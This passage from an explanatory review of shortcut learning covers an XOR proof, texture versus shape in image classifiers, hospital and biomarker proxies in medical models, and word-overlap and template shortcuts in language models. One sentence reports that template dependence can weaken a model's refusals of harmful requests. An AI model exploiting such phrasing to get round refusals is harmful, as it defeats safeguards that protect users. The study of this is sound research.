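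Researchers still measure availability in different ways, which makes it the weaker of the two concepts. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which adopts both terms, says that availability is much harder to define uniquely than predictivity. Earlier measures include how slowly a feature varies with the input and how well a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rises with the feature's correlation with the label, so it does not separate availability from predictivity. On Waterbirds, which had several shortcuts, the measure also missed one that the network learned later than another. Unless researchers measure availability before training, calling a feature "available" may only restate that the network used it.

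### A proof for the XOR problem

The theory so far covers linear models, very wide networks that behave almost like linear ones, or cases where the simple feature is always right. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for a nonlinear network and an imperfect shortcut, when both layers are trained in the standard way.

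Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The class is y = −x₁x₂, which is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal. This function is exclusive or (XOR). Neither x₁ nor x₂ is informative by itself, and no weighted sum of the inputs computes the class. The third number is the shortcut, which equals y in most examples (the majority group) and −y in the remaining share λ (the minority group). The other d − 3 numbers are noise.

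The network has p hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Four hidden units are enough to compute XOR exactly. Margalit Glasgow had already proved in 2024 that this kind of network, trained this way, learns XOR when no shortcut is present, and that the number of examples it needs grows only slightly faster than d. So if the network fails when x₃ is informative, the shortcut must be responsible.

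Training goes through three phases. At first all outputs are close to zero, so every example has a gradient factor of about ½. In the first phase, which is very short, the weight on x₃ in each hidden unit takes the same sign as that unit's output weight a.

The shortcut weight then grows exponentially, because each step adds an amount proportional to the weight's current size plus a constant that depends on the starting weights. The weights in the XOR direction can also grow by a fixed percentage per step, but their constant is smaller by a factor of about √d. This is because a ReLU unit is linear wherever it is switched on, and linear functions carry no information about XOR. The XOR weights therefore get useful gradient only from examples in which x₁ and x₂ decide whether the unit switches on, and such examples are rare because the sum includes many noise inputs. By the end of this phase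 the network classifies almost every example by x₃ alone.

The last phase takes up most of the run. Majority examples now have a margin of about +γ and minority examples about −γ, where γ grows with the shortcut weight. The gradient factor for the majority falls roughly as e^(−γ), and the growth of the XOR weights slows with it. This is gradient starvation again, in a network that nobody has approximated as linear. Minority examples are different. The network gets them wrong, so their factor stays near 1 and they keep pushing against the shortcut. The net change in the shortcut weight w₃ at learning rate η is about

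Δw₃ ≈ η · w₃ · [(1 − λ) − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))]

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d as d grows, which keeps the bracket positive to the end of the run. It also sets conditions on the learning rate, width, starting weights and batch size. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, the trained network's accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. These accuracies therefore tend to 1 and 0 as d increases. The run lasts about as many steps as it takes to learn XOR without the shortcut, and the theorem does not cover further training.

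The condition on λ is strong because it requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A real dataset has a fixed number of inputs and a fixed minority, so the theorem gives no exact prediction for it. But the phases do appear in a simulation with 100 inputs and a 10% minority.

If λ stays constant, the shortcut weight stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). This is the log-odds of a cue that is correct in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. For a 10% minority it is 2.20, the same as for the shape cue in the first cow example. Minority examples can then drive the learning of XOR. In simulations with larger minorities, the shortcut weight rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned XOR around step 500. The network split into separate sets of units for XOR and the shortcut, and never fully lost the shortcut.

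LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary. They support it with an idealised model of a single hidden unit, which gives a formula for the time at which the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight. With a starting XOR weight of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Minority share λ | Margin γ at which the shortcut levels off | Steps until XOR overtakes it |
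|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 370 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 11,400 |

In the idealised model, a constant minority only delays the learning of XOR, though the delay is long when the minority is small. This has not been proved for the full network. The theorem covers only two-layer networks with ±1 inputs, one signal and one shortcut. It also assumes that training never reuses examples, but most practical training on small datasets does.

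### Larger networks

A larger network can do worse on the worst group than a smaller one, even though it has more capacity to learn both features. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* when they reweighted the loss so that each group counted equally, a common remedy. They call a model overparameterised when it is larger than it needs to be to reach zero training error. Under ERM, without the reweighting, their models did badly on the worst group at every size.

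| Dataset | Small model, worst-group test error | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. The small models could not fit every training example, and their worst-group training errors were 12.4% and 17.7%. The large models memorised the minority examples, as the earlier Waterbirds network had. Reweighting does little to prevent this, because multiplying a loss that is already close to zero has almost no effect.

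Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise. Their synthetic data fit this explanation well. They used 3,000 examples with a 10% minority, a clear shortcut and very noisy core features. A rule based on the shortcut misclassifies the minority, or 300 examples, while the best rule based on the core features misclassifies about 16% of the data, or around 480. The shortcut therefore leaves fewer examples to memorise, and large models used it. If the majority and minority groups were the same size, the shortcut would leave 1,500 examples to memorise, and large models had lower worst-group error than smaller ones in that setting. Large models also did best after the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise.

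The same count may explain why discarding majority examples can work where reweighting fails. If 300 majority examples are kept along with the 300 minority examples, the shortcut misclassifies 300 of the 600, while the core features misclassify only about 95. On the image datasets, a large model trained on such a subset, which contained less than 5% of the data, did about as well on the worst group as a small model trained on all the data.

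The model with the lowest average error can thus differ from the one with the lowest worst-group error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower a model's loss on data like the training data.

### From small networks to large pretrained ones

Large models today usually go through broad pretraining and then shorter fine-tuning. The proofs above start from random or zero weights or treat the features as fixed, so none applies directly to such a model. However, some parts of the argument do not depend on model size.

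Language models train on a cross-entropy loss, in which the gradient for the score of the right answer is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives it. Gradient starvation can therefore occur at any scale, but only where a shortcut makes the loss small. In pretraining on text this is often not the case, because many continuations are plausible and the next word stays uncertain, so a feature that would improve the prediction keeps receiving gradient. In fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled examples, a large model can fit all of them, which makes it overparameterised in the sense of Sagawa and colleagues, and its margins can grow until little gradient is left. On this reasoning, gradient starvation and the effect of overparameterisation should both matter more in narrow fine-tuning than in broad pretraining.

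The argument from simplicity applies less well to pretrained models, because pretraining changes which features are simple. XOR was at a disadvantage because the network had to learn to compute the product x₁x₂. If pretraining had already produced a unit that computes this product, XOR would be a linear feature and could start with no disadvantage relative to the shortcut. This fits an earlier experiment that Hermann and colleagues cite, in which networks typically favoured whichever of two equally predictive features a linear classifier could read more easily from the network before training. For a pretrained model, the corresponding comparison is between the features it can already represent when fine-tuning begins. These may include an animal's shape, but they will also include grass and sand.

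Pretraining did not prevent the failure in the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, whose classifiers took their inputs from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The larger classifiers did much worse on the worst group than the small ones. Both used the same inputs, so those inputs contained enough information about the birds. Methods that retrain only a network's last layer also rely on the intended feature being present but underused. This situation resembles the constant-minority simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar, in which the network learned both features, more than the experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which the networks' predictions did not depend on the more complex feature at all.

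## Cues that image classifiers and medical models rely on

Unlike the slab and XOR data, photographs and medical scans come with no list of the features a network could rely on. To find out which ones a network uses, researchers have put conflicting cues in one picture, weakened one cue and measured the drop in accuracy, or tested the network on data from another source. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same network, which is one reason for the long dispute over whether image classifiers rely on texture or shape.

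### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common view that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, and started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, all of which the four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture indicated different categories. ResNet-50's top prediction for one of these, a cat with elephant skin, was "Indian elephant".

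People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The table counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. (For a substantial fraction of the images, people and networks gave some other answer.)

| | Answered by shape | Answered by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
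| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. The network's top prediction matched the shape for only 5 of them. Shape influenced the network more than texture did for artefacts and rigid objects, but less for animals.

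A network needs to learn little about whole shapes to classify most ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested a BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that takes in patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot use their arrangement. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, its five highest-scoring answers included the right class 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. They then used style transfer to replace the texture of every picture with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When trained and tested on these pictures, the BagNet scored 10.0% on the same measure and the normal ResNet-50 scored 79.0%.

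The ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures gave 81% of its answers by shape in the original conflict test, compared with 22% after ordinary training. It also transferred much better between the two collections, scoring 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet, whereas the ordinary network scored 16.4% on the repainted version. We would expect this if texture is a shortcut that works only on the original photographs and shape works on both. The retrained network was also more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion in the study, such as added noise or changed contrast, but not under blurring.

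### Weakening a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict images. First, the "texture" taken from a picture of chairs or clocks includes colour and pieces of contour, so an answer that matches the texture picture need not be due to texture. Second, style transfer spreads this texture over the background, so it covers a larger area than the shape. Third, human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The second objection concerns availability, the property that made ResNet-18 over-rely on a circle when the circle covered more pixels than a square.

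Their own test weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 by 3 grid leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold an ear or a wheel, and they treat this as suppressing global shape. A 6 by 6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide and breaks up local shape as well. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified the results. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

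| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ViT is a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. The basic ResNet-50, a convolutional network, kept 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture but only 28% on images without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude from such results that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

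That comparison across columns is weaker than it looks, because the manipulations were not equally strong. On 800 ImageNet pictures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture by the paper's own measures, and the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The 80% figure was therefore measured after removing about half of the texture, and the 28% figure after removing most of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filters reduce a feature without eliminating it. Comparisons down a column don't have this problem, because people and networks saw the same pictures. They show that the basic ResNet-50 depends more than people do on both texture and local shape. When the texture was smoothed, for example, the network lost 20.5% of its accuracy and people lost 2.1%.

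Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "texture". Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and count a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture. The curve of a bottle's neck would then be part of a texture in the 2018 study but a local shape in the 2025 one. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that recognises small, distinctive pieces of an object and makes little use of how those pieces are arranged.

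Training also affected the results in both studies. The same ResNet-50 architecture kept 28% of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle after basic training and 62% after a modern recipe, about as much as ViT. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues instead that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from the architecture and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with a ResNet-50 that went from 22% to 81% shape answers when only the training pictures changed. But EfficientNet kept just 24% of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, so a better recipe does not guarantee that a network will withstand shuffling. The gains from modern recipes may also come partly from training on pictures altered in ways similar to the test. Such recipes can include augmentations like Cutout, which blanks out a square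 of the picture during training and so has something in common with shuffling squares.

### Outlines on their own

People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the 3 by 3 shuffle. They too can recognise an object from a single part, such as an ear or a wheel, so the shuffled pictures cannot show whether a network can recognise an object from its outline alone.

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared how people and more than 200 networks recognised objects in 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to the news agency dpa-AFX (*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, 2026). Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved the inner details and destroyed the outline. No network reproduced the human pattern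 across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on images together with text came closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

A follow-up experiment used outlines of animals and objects filled with small crosses. People still named the cat or the butterfly easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode".

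These results are better evidence about global shape than the shuffled squares, but they have a weakness that Geirhos and colleagues noted in their own silhouette test. A network trained on photographs may do badly on a silhouette because it has never seen anything like one. This objection applies less to the crosses, because the networks' mistakes were not arbitrary. Crossword puzzles and chain mail are both ImageNet classes, and both consist of small repeated marks, so the local pattern evidently determined the answer.

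A network can favour shape over texture and still recognise shapes poorly. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) reports a test of five top-performing networks on images that showed only an object's outer contour and a misleading texture. The networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Calculated as in the 2018 table, their shape share was 56%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. But people who were asked to name the shape got it right in 87% of trials. The tasks differed, since such networks can't be instructed to attend to shape, but even the networks' correct shape and texture answers together made up only 62% of trials. The shape share is a poor measure of progress on its own because it also rises when a network gets worse at recognising textures.

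### Frequencies and patterns that people cannot see

A network's features need not match the categories that people find natural, such as shape, texture and colour. Any image can also be written as a sum of regular wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carry edges and fine detail. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) uses the term "frequency shortcut" for cases where a network recognises a class from a limited set of these frequencies.

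In that paper's experiments on synthetic data with a bias planted in different frequency bands, networks first learned whichever frequencies best distinguished the classes, whether low or high. The general preference for simple solutions is therefore not just a preference for low frequencies. On photographs, the shortcuts were sometimes textures and sometimes shapes, depending on which made the task easier, so a network that relies on shape has not necessarily learned the intended feature. Larger networks and data augmentation did not fully prevent these shortcuts. Some shortcuts also worked on out-of-distribution test sets, where they can raise a network's score, just as counting white pixels passed the random-position test for stars and moons.

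A network may also use patterns too faint for people to see. Researchers had known for years that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the perturbation changes features that do predict the class. Many researchers had regarded the wrong answers as a defect of the particular network.

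They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With y = +1 or −1 for the two classes, the feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set of small ones:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature predicts the class on ordinary pictures, but someone can reverse that prediction by making small changes to a picture.

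To show that such features exist in ordinary data, the researchers perturbed each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until a trained network assigned it to a different class. The total size of each perturbation was at most 0.5 (the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, this changes each by less than 1% of its range. The researchers then relabelled each picture with the class the network had assigned, so a picture that looked like a dog to any person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels.

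In one version of the experiment, the new class was chosen at random, so the visible object did not help to predict the label. The new network scored 63.3% on the ordinary test set, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It could not have learned anything about real images from the perturbations if they had been quirks of the first network. In a stricter version, images of each class were given the label of the next class on the list. The new network still scored 43.7% on the ordinary test set, whereas a network that had learned from the visible object would have answered with the next class and got nearly everything wrong.

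Responses in the journal Distill narrowed the claim somewhat. Gabriel Goh found that some robust features had leaked into the perturbations in the random version and could account for part of the 63.3%, but he found no such leak in the stricter version. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but carry no features that another network can learn from, so such features explain only some adversarial examples.

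An i.i.d. test cannot reveal whether a classifier relies on these patterns, just as it cannot reveal reliance on position in the stars-and-moons data. If the classifier is supposed to give the same answer for two pictures that look identical to people, these patterns are unintended cues, and relying on them will make it fail under adversarial attack.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

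Burgert and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on five collections of medical images, and removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of them. One collection, of chest X-rays, was already grey. Pathologists stain tissue to make its structure visible, so relying on colour can be legitimate for tissue images. But the shade of a stain also varies between laboratories and can reveal where a slide was made.

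The origin of an image can help predict disease when hospitals differ in the proportion of their patients who have it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues examined this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

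Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of those from NIH, and networks could identify the source of an X-ray with over 99.9% accuracy. A classifier could therefore do well by ranking X-rays by hospital alone, without using any information about the lungs. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Because a score based on hospital has only two values, its AUC is the average of these two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this ranking.

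This does not prove that the network used the hospital as a cue, so the researchers tested this by varying the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals in the training data. A larger difference improved performance on new data from the same two hospitals but not on data from outside. Hospitals leave many traces on an X-ray, including the metal tokens that technicians place on the film to mark left and right. Portable scanners are another possible cue, since hospitals use them for patients too ill to leave their beds.

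Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often assembled training data by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another. A network could then reach an AUC of 1 by recognising only which collection an X-ray came from. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested networks trained on such data. The networks' AUC was about 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections and below 0.8 on X-rays from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted text and markers at the edges of the image, or the position of the shoulders, instead of the lungs.

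### Tumour markers that occur together

Testing a model at another hospital can reveal that it relies on a cue specific to the hospital that supplied its training data. The test may miss a cue associated with the disease itself, because that correlation also holds at other hospitals. A large study has examined such cues in cancer pathology.

Doctors choose some cancer treatments by biomarkers, which are measurable properties of a tumour, such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratories normally test for these with molecular methods. Models that predict them from an ordinary microscope slide would be faster and cheaper, and they work well for some biomarkers. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* (2022) cites a model that detected microsatellite instability (MSI) in bowel cancer with an AUC of 0.96 on patients from outside the training data. MSI is a build-up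 of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, and it occurs when a tumour can no longer repair copying mistakes. It tends to come with visible changes in the tissue, including large numbers of immune cells.

Mutations in another gene, BRAF, often occur in the same tumours. In many non-inherited bowel cancers with MSI, the tumour has switched off a DNA repair gene called MLH1, and tumours that do this frequently have a BRAF mutation as well. A model trained to predict BRAF status can therefore lower its loss by detecting MSI, whether or not the BRAF mutation leaves a visible trace of its own. Suppose 1,000 bowel tumours divide as follows (the numbers are invented, but not far from real rates):

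| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No MSI | 50 | 800 |

A perfect detector of microsatellite instability (MSI), used to predict BRAF mutations, flags 60 of the 110 mutated tumours (55%) and correctly clears 800 of the other 890 (90%). Its AUC is 0.72, though it has no direct information about BRAF. It should do about as well at any other hospital with a similar mix of patients. But it flags all 150 tumours with MSI, so its AUC within that group is 0.5.

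Dawood, Minhas and colleagues applied this kind of subgroup test to leading methods in a 2026 paper in Nature Biomedical Engineering, using more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the models' accuracy fell substantially within a single subgroup, such as MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers.

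A model that used both MSI and a direct sign of the BRAF mutation would also lose accuracy within the MSI subgroup, because one of its two cues would no longer vary, so a fall of this kind does not show that a model relies on MSI alone. The accuracy that remains in the subgroup indicates how much direct information the model has. The subgroups also depend on the quality of the molecular labels. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that laboratories determine both MSI and BRAF status by several methods, whose results do not always agree. Some apparent errors by a model may therefore be disagreements between laboratory tests.

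The researchers also compared the models with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. For certain biomarkers, the models reached just over 80% accuracy, and grade alone reached about 75%. This small gap, together with the drop among high-grade tumours, makes it quite plausible that the models were relying on grade. The gap alone does not prove this, because two predictors can have similar accuracy and use different information. The models also improved only modestly on a rating that pathologists already record.

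### When a correlated cue is good enough

Doctors routinely use correlated signs, so it seems reasonable for software to use them too. The University of Warwick says such models could be valuable for screening, deciding which patients to test first, and selecting candidates in drug development. Whether a model that detects microsatellite instability (MSI) is useful for predicting BRAF mutations depends on the decision it will inform.

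Suppose a laboratory can afford molecular tests for only 150 of the 1,000 tumours in the table. If it picks them at random, it will find about 17 BRAF mutations. If it picks the ones with MSI, it will find 60. The correlation is doing useful work here, and since the molecular test follows, a wrong guess costs little for those patients. (The 50 mutated tumours without MSI go undetected, so a negative prediction should not count as a negative test.)

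If a doctor used the same detector to prescribe a drug that targets the mutated BRAF protein, 90 of the 150 patients who received the drug would not have that protein. The detector would also miss 50 patients who have the mutation, so they would not be given the drug.

A model that infers BRAF status from microsatellite instability (MSI) cannot help doctors assess whether a patient with an MSI bowel tumour has Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that can also affect relatives. Doctors test these tumours for a BRAF mutation because finding one makes Lynch syndrome unlikely. All of the tumours have MSI, so the model cannot distinguish those with the mutation from those without it.

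The correlation also has to hold where the model is used. The link between MSI and BRAF is biological, or "world-induced" in Steinmann and colleagues' terms, so a new scanner will not remove it, but its strength depends on the patients. At a clinic that treats many families with Lynch syndrome, perhaps only 15 of 150 tumours with MSI (10%) would have a BRAF mutation, compared with about 6% of tumours without MSI. The detector would then be almost worthless even for choosing whom to test. Hospital identity is a worse cue for pneumonia because all patients in a hospital share it, so it can't help a doctor there decide which of two patients is ill.

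A cue can be accurate and stable and still mislead a doctor who already has the same information. For example, suppose half of all patients have a marker, which a tumour's grade predicts correctly 75% of the time and a model predicts correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, their log-odds of 1.10 and 1.39 add up to 2.49, so a doctor can be 92% confident that the marker is present when both indicate it. But if the model gets most of its accuracy from the grade, the doctor has counted the same evidence twice, and the right figure may be little more than 80%. Reporting the two accuracies side by side would not reveal this, so doctors would also need to know how accurate the model is among patients with the same grade.

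## Surface cues in language and multimodal models

Text also contains shortcuts. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on who did what to whom, but in common training data, a cruder check of whether the two sentences share words usually gives the same answer. Language models can also pick up on the grammatical form of a question or the length of an answer, and models that take both images and text can answer from the wording of a question without using the image.

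### Word overlap

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the same check gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) calls this the lexical overlap heuristic. In its two narrower forms, a model accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, or any complete clause or phrase in it. A model using the second form would wrongly conclude that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

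Their models were trained on MNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs. It contained 2,158 pairs that supported the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it, so the heuristic was right 89% of the time where it applied. About half of the exceptions (133) had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut, based on negation, while keeping the first.

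McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from sentence templates, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each heuristic. Each heuristic gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models that did well on MNLI's own test got nearly all of the first half right but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, a pretrained language model that was the best of the four and the state of the art at the time, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Other researchers had found that BERT did well on a task that required telling a verb's subject from its object, so it probably had the grammatical information but did not use it here. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training set made the failures less severe, which fits this explanation.

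In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the subject–object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%.

This is underspecification, but all the copies fell well short of the intended rule. On the HANS pairs that target word overlap and have "no" as the right answer, the worst copy scored 5% and the best 55%, so the copies ranged from almost always following the overlap to following it about half the time. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that a later analysis found the better and worse copies in separate basins of the loss landscape, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, a little more training on the same data is unlikely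 to move a copy out of the wrong basin.

### Sentence templates and subject areas

Large language models train on text that is far more varied than MNLI, but it also has regularities. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that recur often in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography tend to follow one template and questions about food another, a model can infer the subject area from the grammar. The paper counts a template t as spuriously predictive in a subject area d when P(t | d) is much larger than P(t), the template's frequency in the whole dataset. In its main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same template but has no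 meaning.

To control the correlation, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as the pair Paris and France for the relation "country", and gave each type of relation its own template. They kept the wording vague, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", so it would not reveal the subject area. The training set had 21,606 such sentences, covering 17 types of relation from four areas (places, people, organisations and creative works). They fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences and then had them complete sentences.

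The test varied the meaning and the grammar separately. Some sentences kept the template but replaced key words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same part of speech. Others were paraphrases with a different grammatical form. Each version also had a cross-domain counterpart, which put a fact in the template of another relation, for example a country in the sentence form for genres. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy, first with a fact's own template and then with another relation's.

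| Wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when a question used another relation's training wording instead of the fact's own, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with antonyms made almost no difference as long as the template stayed the same, but that result is a little hard to interpret because a question like "Where is Paris undefined?" has no right answer. Random words with the right parts of speech in the right order gave at most 24% accuracy, even with the fact's own template, so grammar alone did not trigger the answer. The models seem to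 have needed a fluent sentence in a familiar form.

A person has both a birthplace and an occupation, so when a vaguely worded sentence mentions only an "association", its template may be the only sign of which one to give. In that case, following the template was a good rule for the training data, like following the background in the first cow example. The experiment shows that models with up to 13 billion parameters can tie templates to subject areas, but not that they would prefer a template to clear wording.

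Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in finished models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data. Here they could not set the templates, so they called a template "in-domain" for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and "cross-domain" if the model did not. They then replaced words in both kinds of prompt with synonyms.

| Model | Sentiment of tweets | Entailment |
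|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

This is weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment. The split depends on the model's own successes, so a model that is sensitive to wording for any reason will tend to do worse on the "cross-domain" side. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could confirm only for OLMo-2 that the model had trained on these data. In their abstract they list Llama-4-Maverick among the affected models, but in their results section they attribute its steady scores on entailment to memorisation. On tweets, its accuracy with antonyms did fall from 67% to 22%, but all its tweet scores are close to multiples of one sixth or one ninth, which suggests a very small sample.

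They also report that dependence on templates can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might use them to work out what an oddly phrased question means.

### Three ways of post-training

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by further training on examples of good and bad answers, known as post-training. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three methods:

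- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a good answer word by word.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes single answers marked good or bad, and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so.

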